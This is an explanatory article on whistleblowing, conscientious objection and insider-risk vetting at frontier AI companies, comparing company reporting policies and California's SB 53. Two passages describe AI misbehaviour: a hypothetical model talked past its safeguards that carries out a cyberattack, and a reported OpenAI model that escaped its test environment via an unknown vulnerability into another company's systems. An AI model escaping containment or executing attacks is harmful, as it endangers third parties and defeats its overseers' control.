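# Conscientious objection and internal whistleblowing at AI companies, and how security vetting can treat concerned employees as threats

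## What internal dissent at an AI company is, and why it meets security

Internal dissent at an AI company is opposition by people who work there to what the company builds or how it handles the dangers. It ranges from arguing in a meeting to sending a document to a journalist. It matters most at the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies employ people to look for dangers in their models, and sometimes one of them concludes that the company is hiding or ignoring what they found. The companies also hold secrets that rivals and foreign governments want, so their security staff watch employees for theft and leaks. A worried researcher can therefore come under security investigation even if nobody set out to punish a critic.

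In a hypothetical case, a researcher at a frontier developer tests a new model before its release. In one test, she talks the model past its safeguards, and it plans and carries out a cyberattack that would have done serious damage outside the lab. Weeks later, she reads the risk report, in which the company assesses how dangerous the model is and justifies releasing it. Her result is missing, and she does not know why. Someone may have found a flaw in the test, run out of time, or decided that the result would delay the launch.

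### Five things she can do

She can argue with colleagues. She might ask the report's editor what happened, post the result in the team's chat, or say in a meeting that the report is misleading. Nothing leaves the company, and often this is enough, because the editor points to a bug in the test or puts the result back. It still carries some risk. *The Sound of Silence* (2016), a white paper for Canada's federal whistleblowing office, the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, found that public servants could fear reprisal for any form of dissent, not just for alleging serious wrongdoing.

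An employee can raise a concern through an internal channel set up by the company, such as a hotline, a compliance officer or a board committee. This creates a record and makes someone responsible for answering. It also counts as whistleblowing, although people usually use that word for going outside the company. The most widely used definition, from Janet Near and Marcia Miceli in 1985, covers the disclosure of "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" to anyone who may be able to act on it. For AI, the definition also has to cover dangers, since a model that can attack a power grid is not a practice.

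She can refuse the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* defines conscientious objection as refusing to conform to a rule, mandate or legal directive out of personal opposition to it. In a workplace, that means openly declining a task because one thinks it wrong, and accepting that one may be penalized. The researcher tells her manager that she will not put her name to the report. Some philosophers doubt the sincerity of an objector who hides the refusal, and a researcher who works slowly without saying why is not conscientiously objecting in this sense. Refusal spares her from taking part, but the report can still go out under someone else's name, and nobody outside the company learns of the problem.

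She can report to an authority, such as a regulator or a prosecutor. This takes confidential information outside the company, but to a body with power to act. If a statute covers what she says, who she is and whom she tells, her report is a protected disclosure, and the company may not lawfully punish her for it. If she misjudges one of those conditions, the law may protect her no more than someone who went to a newspaper.

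Or she can leak the result, which means passing it to a journalist without permission and outside any route that the law protects. The word refers to the route, whatever her motive. She might send a reporter the same two pages she would have sent a regulator, for the same reason.

People who want more protection for AI employees disagree about whether it should cover going public. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an anonymous process reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert body, wherever an adequate one exists. Where none exists, they wrote, employees should keep the freedom to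 go to the public. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) also wanted stronger protection, but warned that too broad a law might let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors without penalty. The federal bill they favoured protected reports to government officials and within the company, but not to the press or watchdog groups.

Many employees who have concerns do not act on them. The Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner reports that, in a survey of Canadian federal employees, few of those who encountered inappropriate behaviour at work took any action. When asked why, 54 per cent said they thought speaking up would make no difference, and 45 per cent said they feared reprisal.

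### Why insiders matter here

Most of what outsiders know about a frontier model comes from the company that made it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, cited a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they publish. The developers averaged 47 per cent for information about risks and 31 per cent for information about how they reduce those risks. Test results, near misses and models that a company uses only internally can all stay within a small group of staff. Bullock and Arnold argue that the people who helped to build a model are often the only ones with both the information and the expertise to spot its dangers.

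*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. It exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. If the model had stopped just before reaching those systems, the incident would have been a near-miss, and the traces might have existed only in OpenAI's own logs.

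Governments could also get such information through audits, outside testing or compulsory incident reports, but Bullock and Arnold argue that insiders stay useful even in industries that have all three. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices one of the most closely regulated markets, has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since its programme began in 2012. The comparison is fair on the value of tips, but it applies less well to AI in another respect, because a person who reports securities fraud is reporting a crime with a settled definition.

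The AI researcher often has no such crime to point to. Bommasani and colleagues found that many existing whistleblower protections centre on violations of law, and gave the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may be clearly risky but legal. Bullock and Arnold considered a hypothetical similar to the researcher's case, in which a company finds that its model can carry out devastating cyberattacks, adds weak safeguards and misstates the test results in public. They thought it highly uncertain whether the company had broken the law, and doubted that an employee who told the government in confidence would have any remedy if the company fired her.

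They wrote before California passed SB 53, a frontier AI statute that partly closes the gap. As Sayidali and colleagues describe it, the statute covers an employee who reports a danger only if the feared harm is "catastrophic", meaning over 50 people killed or injured, or $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers have a reason to set some threshold, since without one the law would cover any speculative fear about the future. But the threshold means our researcher has to estimate how many people the cyberattack might have hurt before she can know whether she is protected.

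### What the companies are guarding

Model weights are the numbers that training produces. They are enormously expensive to train but cheap to copy, so a thief who gets them can run the model without paying for the training, and can also remove its safeguards. Training methods can be even easier to take, since a few pages of notes or what a researcher remembers may save a rival months of work. Bommasani and colleagues call weights "high-value assets" and want developers to disclose how well they protect them from theft by insiders and outsiders.

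This secrecy is partly a safety measure. Someone who fears that an AI model could help carry out a cyberattack should also fear a criminal group obtaining that model. The federal bill that Bullock and Arnold discuss would protect employees who report security holes that could let a foreign state steal model weights.

Some confidential information is more dangerous to disclose than the rest. Bommasani and colleagues argue that general facts about a model's risks can usually be public without weakening security, while the details of a specific vulnerability call for care and advance notice to those who can fix it. In the researcher's case, a rival would learn very little from the sentence "the model completed a serious cyberattack and the report omits it", but an attacker could use the full test log, which records every step, as instructions.

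Employees do sometimes steal confidential material. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, copied more than two thousand confidential pages to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described the chips, networking hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models, but they were not model weights. During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, then founded another and pitched investors on an AI supercomputer that he would adapt from Google's designs. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, about nineteen months after the first uploads and less than two weeks before he resigned.

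The government has since lost part of its case against Ding. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, although the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. By 19 October Ding was appealing,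 and the State Department had imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Ding should therefore no longer be cited as a convicted spy, but unless his appeal succeeds, the case remains an example of an employee stealing AI secrets.

### Why a critic can look like a thief

The researcher copies the test log and the draft report to a private account because she expects to lose access once she complains. She calls a lawyer and a former colleague who now works at an outside testing group. In a chat with friends on her team, she writes that she no longer trusts the leadership. A security analyst sees only confidential files moving to a personal account, contact with outsiders, and a grievance against management. The first two also appeared in Ding's record.

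The two cases differ mostly in purpose, which is hard to determine from a log. It was also hard to determine in court, where the defence argued that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them" (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). After an eleven-day trial with over a hundred Google documents in evidence, the jury and the judge still disagreed about whether Ding meant to help the Chinese state. An analyst with an afternoon and a list of file transfers will judge purpose less reliably than a court can.

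The security profession's vocabulary adds to the difficulty. Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access harms the organisation, on purpose or by mistake. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary by Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer for the British defence think tank RUSI, defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, or intending to. It lists leaking alongside fraud, sabotage, terrorism and espionage as things insiders do. "Unauthorised" is ambiguous, because when the researcher takes her result to a regulator, the law may authorise the disclosure even though the company has not. A security team that asks only whether the company gave permission will treat a protected disclosure like a theft.

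The confusion also has a moral side. The psychologist James Dungan and colleagues, quoted by the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, compare whistleblowing to an optical illusion that looks like an act of justice from one angle and a grave betrayal from another. In their experiments, people prompted to think about fairness were more willing to report wrongdoing than people prompted to think about loyalty, which is what security staff are paid to think about.

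Security staff have reason to look twice at the researcher. A thief can claim a safety motive after getting caught, and a sincere critic can be careless with a file that would help an attacker. But the warning signs available to security staff are poor. Martin and Mercer, both sympathetic to the field, concede in the RUSI commentary that practitioners struggle to find valid warning signs in people, and that many personnel security practices have little solid evidence behind them. Vetting is therefore bound to produce some false positives, harmless people marked as threats.

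### The job and the shares

A false positive does more damage where dismissal is easy. Most American employees work "at will", which means either side may end the job at any time, for no reason or for any reason the law doesn't forbid. The company does not have to prove misconduct, or even that it believed there was any. Britain and much of Europe require a fair reason, at least after a qualifying period. Under the American rule, the researcher's manager can dismiss her over the copied files, or over "fit", without further explanation. If she thinks the dismissal was retaliation for her complaint, she generally has to show both that the complaint was the real reason and that a law forbids dismissing her for it.

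Retaliation is hard to prove, even for prominent people. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had played no part. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost no one is in a position to prove that the dismissal was retaliation, and that the remaining staff will have noticed.

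Dissent can also put an employee's money at risk. AI companies pay a large part of a researcher's salary in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. Equity usually vests, or becomes the employee's own, in instalments over several years, and an employee who leaves or loses the job forfeits what has not yet vested. Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, because there is no public market and the company normally has a say in who may sell and when. A company can also make keeping vested shares conditional on a promise of silence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory of the 2024 letter, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign such a promise at OpenAI.

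Companies pay this way for ordinary reasons. Equity lets a young firm compete for highly paid staff and gives them a stake in keeping the firm's secrets. But it also means that if the researcher's result delays the launch and the valuation falls, her teammates lose money too. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) identifies a rising company valuation as a collective reward that can lead employees to censor themselves. Colleagues can also punish a whistleblower without orders from management, by shutting them out or making the office unpleasant. A recent hire whose shares are all unvested has much more to lose than a veteran who has already sold some, and may well be the person who ran the test.

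## Raising a concern inside the company

Most people who report wrongdoing try their employer first. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), reports that the whistleblower had first raised the matter internally in 75 per cent of successful cases at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2021. AIWI is a nonprofit that advises insiders at AI companies and presses the companies to publish their reporting policies. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a journalist who has worked extensively with whistleblowers recalls that almost all of them had tried an official channel without success before going to the press.

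A colleague who already knows a test can check a concern about it in an hour, while a regulator would need weeks to understand the setup. But the company also learns that someone is worried, and often who. AIWI reports that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. Much of that figure reflects how many people raise concerns inside the company first. But people who report internally are also likely to face more retaliation, because an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

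A company's policy strongly affects what happens after someone raises a concern internally. In January 2026, AIWI judged OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) to be the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published. Suppose it applies to the researcher whose test result is missing from the risk report. The thirteen-page policy, dated 12 January, covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company.

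### Misconduct or an AI safety concern

OpenAI sorts concerns into Misconduct and AI Safety Concerns. Misconduct is conduct that breaks a law, regulation or company policy, or that creates a workplace health and safety risk. An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's models, products or services could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI sets deadlines and opens a formal investigation only for Misconduct, and it reviews AI Safety Concerns less formally.

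The missing test result could be an AI Safety Concern or Misconduct, depending on why it was left out. OpenAI's examples of AI Safety Concerns include gaps in red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses) and noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, the company's published safety framework. The case fits this category if the report's editor ran out of time and dropped the result. If the editor dropped it to protect the launch date, that may be an intentional violation of a safety policy, which is Misconduct. The researcher needs an investigation to find out which happened.

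She may be able to get around this by citing the law, because OpenAI counts a violation of AI safety law as Misconduct even if it was unintentional. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The statute exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest oversight may not violate it. But OpenAI requires only that the person reporting reasonably believe Misconduct may have occurred. If she writes that the risk report may be misleading under SB 53, the company will find it harder to treat her complaint as a difference of opinion.

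OpenAI has a fair reason for keeping a separate track. Many safety disputes are about judgement, such as whether a model has been tested enough, and a formal investigation would put colleagues under suspicion for a decision that broke no rule. The company also argues that resolving such questions takes a lot of context, so the people doing the work should discuss them first. This reasoning applies better to disagreements about how to interpret a result than to cases where a result has disappeared.

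### Writing down what happened

Before she tells anyone, the researcher should write down the date of the test, the model version, what she did, what the model did, and where the log is stored. She should also note which draft of the risk report she read and who was editing it. She should report what she saw, such as "The result is not in Tuesday's draft," rather than a guess such as "The launch team buried it," because a wrong guess gives the recipient a reason to doubt the rest. OpenAI protects honest mistakes but not claims the reporter knows are false or misleading, and it warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague.

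An early note also records the order of events, which will matter if her manager later finds fault with her work. But it can put her at risk, depending on where she keeps it and what she attaches. In the earlier version of this case, she copied the test log and the draft report to a private account. OpenAI's examples of Misconduct include exfiltrating internal information and taking documents outside its IT systems "unless protected by law". They also include using communication channels that the company has not approved, which could include a group chat on a private messaging app. Gathering evidence for her report could therefore itself be reportable misconduct.

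NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety staff in autumn 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The three employees call that reason a pretext.

It is safer for the employee to leave the log where it is, give its exact location in her report, and ask the company in writing to preserve it, though she will then have no copy if she loses access. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern, partly because a lawyer can advise on how to document it in ways the law protects. That advice is much more useful if she gets it before copying any files.

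### Choosing whom to tell

OpenAI encourages staff to raise an AI Safety Concern in ordinary working discussions. They can also go at any time to its Compliance team or to the Integrity Line, a hotline that takes anonymous reports. For Misconduct, staff can also go to managers, HR, the legal department or a security team called Global Security Investigations.

Her manager is the quickest choice. He knows the test and may be able to get the result back into the report the same afternoon. But he may have approved the omission, or answer to the person who did. OpenAI requires managers to pass concerns on promptly, but a conversation leaves no written record, so she should follow it with a short message restating what she told him.

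The legal department can recognise a problem under SB 53, but its client is the company. AIWI quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, that company lawyers have no obligation to pass complaints to the government and must act in the company's interest. AIWI adds that OpenAI has not ruled out claiming attorney-client privilege over discussions of a report. If the researcher later sued for retaliation, such a claim could deny her access to those discussions.

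Security staff are the natural people to tell about a stolen password or a colleague who is copying model weights. But in this case she would be taking her complaint to the people who look for copied files. OpenAI also lists Security among the teams that may lead a Misconduct investigation, and the policy has no rule on whether they may use a report to investigate the person who made it.

That makes Compliance the most sensible recipient once ordinary discussion has failed. It tracks each concern, brings in experts on the subject and tells the person who raised it the outcome when it can. The policy doesn't mention a way for her to report directly to the board. In late 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that staff could report to a board member or committee. The policy OpenAI issued in January lists neither as a recipient, although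 Compliance may take a case to either.

### Whether to give a name

OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that would identify someone who reports anonymously through the Integrity Line, and that it can exchange messages with the person while they stay anonymous. Yet the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave the company zero out of ten for anonymous two-way reporting. That score is hard to reconcile with the policy's wording, which is a reason to check the institute's other low scores for anonymous two-way reporting before relying on them.

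Software can't hide the researcher's identity if the details of her report reveal it. She ran the test, and perhaps four people know the result. Any account detailed enough to investigate will point to her, and the experts Compliance consults may recognise the work at once. If she leaves out the details that only she would know, Compliance may find the report too vague to act on. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that companies can probably work out who made an internal report when few people could have made it, and that the California statute does not explicitly bar them from trying.

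Anonymity can also hurt her later, because if her manager cuts her responsibilities, it helps if she can show that he knew about her report. Since so few people could have written it, anonymity gives her little protection, and a named report with a request for confidentiality looks better. Anonymity would protect an engineer more if she were one of two hundred people with access to the same document.

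OpenAI promises to share the identity of someone who reports a concern only with those who need to know it. In its EU appendix, it also promises not to disclose that identity beyond authorised staff without the person's explicit consent, unless the law requires it. The main text has no consent rule, so a researcher in an EU country where the appendix applies has a stronger written promise of confidentiality than one in San Francisco.

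### From submission to outcome

An employee's report should include the model's planned release date and ask for an answer before then, because the complaint loses much of its practical value once the model is out.

If OpenAI treats a report as Misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns the case to a team, typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal. An investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator discusses the findings with others who need to know, such as HR, and agrees with "the appropriate manager" on the outcome and any discipline. The person who reported the concern gets an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances.

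The choice of manager is a weak point. OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest when it assigns the case, but does not say how it chooses the manager who must agree on the outcome. If that manager is the executive who approved the risk report, a careful investigation may achieve little. The company may notify the board's Audit Committee of serious allegations, but doesn't commit to doing so.

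For an AI Safety Concern, Compliance and its experts instead ask whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. This review should work well if the executives who approved the release never saw the test result, because Compliance will find that they lacked important information and can take the matter to senior leadership, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

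If they did see the result and chose to leave it out of the report, Compliance could find that the right people decided with the right information, and close the case. But the researcher complained that the report misled its readers, and the review's stated goal does not cover those readers. She should therefore write in her complaint that she is questioning both what the company tells others and whether the release is safe.

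OpenAI sets no deadline for this review, but promises to tell the person who raised the concern when it ends. It warns that some employees will be dissatisfied with the outcome, and asks staff to consider whether a decision they dislike rested on good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. This request is reasonable when both sides agree on the facts. If Compliance finds that a fault in the test environment produced the result, the researcher should accept the omission, provided someone shows her the fault. She would learn nothing more about the result from a bare notice that the review has ended.

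AIWI found no appeals procedure in OpenAI's policy and no way for an employee who disagrees with the outcome of her report to go directly to the Safety and Security Committee. She can return to Compliance with new evidence. OpenAI also permits her to go to a government authority at any time, without giving notice or waiting for the internal process to finish.

### What OpenAI counts as retaliation

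OpenAI forbids retaliation, meaning any adverse action taken because a person used the policy or to discourage people from raising concerns. Its examples include attempted dismissal and demotion, as well as a pattern of isolating someone. OpenAI says retaliation "does not include honest feedback or performance management".

Some exclusion of this kind is necessary, because otherwise an employee who expected a bad review could file a complaint and then call the review retaliation. But a manager could also use a bad review to punish a critic, and a dishonest review can look the same as an honest one. OpenAI does not say who decides whether feedback was honest, or what evidence would count. The exclusion can't sensibly cover every bad review, since the company told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that its policy, then in an earlier version, forbade retaliation through negative performance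 reviews.

For some complaints, including those about retaliation, OpenAI says it may contact the person who complained 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask how things are going. Many companies review performance once or twice a year, so the damaging review could easily come after that. If it does, the written promise may not help her much in court. AIWI notes that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they do so explicitly, and that American employment contracts usually let the company dismiss employees at will.

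### What changed after 2024

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish a whistleblowing policy. The three-page policy followed a public row over the company's non-disclosure agreements. Transformer criticised it for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them.

AIWI evaluated that version with a group of outside specialists and sent OpenAI thirteen recommendations. It judges that the 2026 policy at least partly meets eight of them, including three of the five it had called critical. Compliance now has the central role, AI safety has its own category, and the policy sets dates by which people who report concerns should hear back. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so they may not have caused the changes.

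The new deadlines do not apply to the AI safety category, so they help safety researchers less than AIWI's summary suggests. AIWI praises the category and the deadlines as separate improvements. A researcher who reports a colleague for expense fraud can expect an acknowledgement within two business days, but the company has no deadline for responding to a report about a dangerous model.

AIWI also lists what is still missing: an appeal, legal enforceability, evidence that Compliance is independent of Legal, HR and the executives, and some measure of whether the system works. It calls its assessment preliminary and based it only on the text, so OpenAI may do some of these things without having written them down. But an employee deciding whether to report has only the text to go on.

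### The channel that California requires

Under the text that AGORA reproduces, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had annual revenue above $500 million. An employee may use the process if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the statute's transparency rules.

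The statute requires the company to update the reporter every month on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken. OpenAI's policy promises one update within 30 days and a notice at the end. AIWI lists monthly updates among several statutory requirements that the policy does not explicitly commit to. The company must still provide these updates, but an employee who has read only the policy may not know to ask for them.

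At least once a quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. This helps a researcher with no right of appeal a good deal, because the directors will see her complaint even if Compliance has closed it. But they may see it too late if a release is weeks away. The officers who receive the report may also include the one who approved the omission, because the statute excludes an officer or director only if the employee has alleged wrongdoing by that person. If she writes that "someone" removed the result, the report goes to all of them. So she should name a particular officer if she has real grounds to suspect that person, but she shouldn't guess.

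The channel is open to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which are serious events such as a loss of control that injures someone. The researcher tests models for dangerous abilities, so she very probably qualifies. An engineer in another department who saw the log might not. The Institute for Law & AI argues that California's general whistleblower law probably protects any employee who uses the channel to report a violation of law, but the company might not give everyone access to it. AIWI reads OpenAI's policy as opening its anonymous line to all staff. The statute's whistleblower provisions exclude contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. This gap matters because developers often hire contractors to attack their models in tests.

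The researcher's complaint about the report also fits the statute better than her complaint about the model. A cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, and the Institute for Law & AI takes this to exclude attacks that a person directs. The researcher talked the model past its safeguards before it attacked, so the company could say that she directed the attack. A complaint about the report can avoid that argument, because the statute also forbids large developers from making misleading statements about how they follow their own safety frameworks, whatever the size of the danger. If the framework required the test and the report implies that the company followed the framework in full, she can raise that as a misleading statement.

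The company might also defend this omission as a redaction. The statute lets it redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and the details of a working attack would probably qualify. But the company must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit. It can't easily use this defense if the report gives no sign that anything is missing.

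Lawmakers left the word "reasonable" undefined. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the company's own lawyers could run the reporting process, or an executive who might be the subject of a report. It also found that employees need only good faith to use the process, but the statute protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the report is true.

### Other companies' policies

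In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy for reporting suspected noncompliance only with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks. It keeps its policies on other misconduct private. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, a commercial reporting tool. According to AIWI, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concern that officer. AIWI also credited Anthropic with being the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring its internal whistleblowing system.

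The missing test result would fit this narrower policy rather well. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since February, has rules on the contents, redaction and outside review of its risk reports. A researcher at Anthropic could therefore report the omission as possible noncompliance without showing that anyone intended it. Her difficulty would be that the officer who receives the complaint is an executive with responsibilities under the same framework, and the alternative recipient is another executive.

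Google has a public code of conduct but keeps its more specific whistleblowing policies internal. It told the Future of Life Institute in the late 2025 survey that these policies cover discrepancies between public claims and internal practice, which is almost exactly what the researcher complained about. xAI said it had a non-public policy that explicitly covered only violations of laws and regulations. Meta has a public code of conduct and harassment policy, and answered the institute's 2026 survey. When Transformer asked Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, in December 2025 whether they would publish AI whistleblowing policies, neither replied. Microsoft is not among the nine companies in the institute's index, so there is no comparable assessment of its policy.

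The table's entries for Google, Meta and xAI are based on public documents and the companies' own survey answers, which the Future of Life Institute collected up to 3 June 2026. "None found" means the institute gave no credit for the item, though an unpublished policy might still contain it.

| Policy or law | Recipient | Anonymity | Scope | Deadlines | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Misconduct | Manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, Security or hotline | Yes, with two-way messages | Breaches of law or company policy; workplace dangers | Acknowledgement in 2 business days; update within 30 days | None |
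| OpenAI, AI Safety Concern | Normal working channels, Compliance or hotline | Yes, with two-way messages | Any good-faith concern about harm from its AI | None; notice when the review ends | None |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president | Yes, with two-way messages | Noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy | None found | None found |
| Google | Several channels, one for reports about senior executives | Yes, by its own account | Law, safety framework, safety concerns, misleading public claims | No set acknowledgement; slight credit for later feedback | Partial credit |
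| Meta | Several channels, one run by an outside provider | No two-way system found | Includes breaches of AI safety commitments | None found | None found |
| xAI | Manager, HR or Legal | Yes, with no stated technical protection | Breaches of law | None found | None found |
| SB 53 minimum | Company's choice; officers and directors see reports quarterly | Required | Catastrophic risk; breaches of the statute's transparency rules | Monthly update | Not required |

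Google does well in places, but its entries depend mostly on what it has told the institute about documents outsiders can't read. Companies have reasons to be wary of encouraging reports. Transformer mentions executives' fear that staff will release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. That is a weak reason to hide the policy, since a list of recipients and deadlines contains no trade secrets. One AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get companies to publish their policies. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name the company.

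Publishing the policy also helps employees. AIWI says many staff don't learn that a reporting system exists until it is too late. A worried researcher can read a public policy at home, or show it to a lawyer, before anyone at the company knows she is considering a report. If the policy is only on the company's intranet, the server may log that she opened it.

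## Refusing work, signing petitions and resigning

An employee who has raised a concern and lost the argument can still decline to take part. The researcher could do this if Compliance closed her case and the risk report was about to go out without her result. Conscientious objection works best as a short procedure.

She should first decide what she will refuse to do. If she only refuses to put her name to the report while the result is missing, her manager can work around that in an afternoon, but refusing to work on the model at all would rule out most of her job. She should then give her reason in writing, offer to do other work, such as another evaluation, and ask for an answer from someone who can reassign her. If she does this the night before the launch, it will look like an attempt to block the release.

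When an employee objects to a task, the company may excuse her, reassign her or insist. If it insists, she can do the work under written protest, contest the order through an internal channel or a lawyer, or refuse and accept discipline. She should not agree and then do the work badly, which would be sabotage and would give the company a good reason to dismiss her.

### What the law protects

American employees have no general right to refuse lawful work. Their clearest protection is for refusing to break the law. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), California's Supreme Court let a man sue an oil company for allegedly firing him because he refused to help fix petrol prices. The state's Labor Code also forbids retaliation against an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would violate a statute or regulation. That could help the researcher, because a misleading risk report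 may violate SB 53. But a California appeal court held in 2019 that an employee who refuses must show that the activity would actually have broken the law. An employee who reports a violation needs only reasonable cause to believe that the law was broken. If the researcher is honestly mistaken about the law, she could therefore be protected for reporting the omission but not for refusing to work on the document.

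Employees have much less legal protection when they refuse work that is dangerous but not illegal. Grace Pierce, a doctor at Ortho Pharmaceutical, opposed human trials of a diarrhoea drug for children because it contained a lot of saccharin, which some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. The company took her off the project, she resigned, and in 1980 she lost her case in New Jersey's Supreme Court. The judges accepted that a professional code of ethics might sometimes justify a refusal, but treated her case as a difference of medical opinion. They feared chaos if one researcher's conscience could decide whether a project continued. Many disputes about AI safety would also look to a court like differences of opinion.

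Religious objectors have a stronger claim. Federal law requires employers with at least 15 staff to accommodate religious practice unless doing so would substantially burden the business. The law also covers moral beliefs held as strongly as religious ones, but not political opinions. A lifelong pacifist at Google might be entitled to a transfer off a Pentagon contract, but a colleague who thinks the contract is bad policy would not be.

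Federal labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, even if they have no union, but it does not protect supervisors. A joint letter asking the company not to punish people who decline military projects probably qualifies, but a letter about what a customer does with the product may not. The National Labor Relations Board also does not protect partial strikes, in which employees refuse some tasks while drawing pay for the rest. This is a problem for conscientious objectors, who usually want to refuse one project and carry on with the others.

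Britain goes further in protecting secular convictions. The Equality Act 2010 forbids employers to discriminate because of philosophical belief, and employees can bring a claim from their first day. In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), an appeal tribunal held that belief in a moral duty to limit climate change could qualify. It required a belief to be genuine, serious, coherent, about a weighty matter, and compatible with human dignity and other people's rights. It also excluded any "opinion or viewpoint based on the present state of information available". A conviction that machines should never decide to kill would probably pass. An estimate that AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone looks more like an opinion, unless the employee can show that a moral duty follows from it.

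Even a protected belief does not give an employee a right to refuse work. Lillian Ladele, a registrar in the London borough of Islington, refused on religious grounds to conduct civil partnerships. She lost her case because the courts accepted that the council could require every registrar to serve all couples equally. An AI company would need a comparably good reason for requiring an employee to do work they object to, and a small team would find it easier to give one than a large department.

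### Conscience clauses in medicine

Some health workers have a legal right to refuse certain work. Under Britain's Abortion Act 1967, nobody has a duty to participate in an abortion to which they conscientiously object, except to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. In the United States, the Church Amendments of the 1970s protect staff who refuse to assist with abortions or sterilisations at many federally funded institutions. One provision also covers research that the federal health department funds. American courts have mostly held that individuals cannot sue under these amendments, so staff depend on the department to enforce them.

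These clauses work because they name a particular procedure, and the hospital can usually find someone else to perform it. In 2014, two Glasgow midwives asked the UK Supreme Court to extend the British clause to supervising and supporting colleagues who carried out abortions. The court ruled that the right to object covered only hands-on participation. A similar clause at an AI company would cover an engineer who adapts a model for a military customer, but probably not the far larger number who train the general-purpose model the customer uses.

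Widespread refusal also burdens other people. More than 60 per cent of gynaecologists in Italy decline to perform abortions, and some hospitals there cannot offer them. Employers have reason to worry that, under a right to refuse, enough individual refusals could amount to a veto. In medicine, legislators partly addressed that worry by excluding emergencies from the right.

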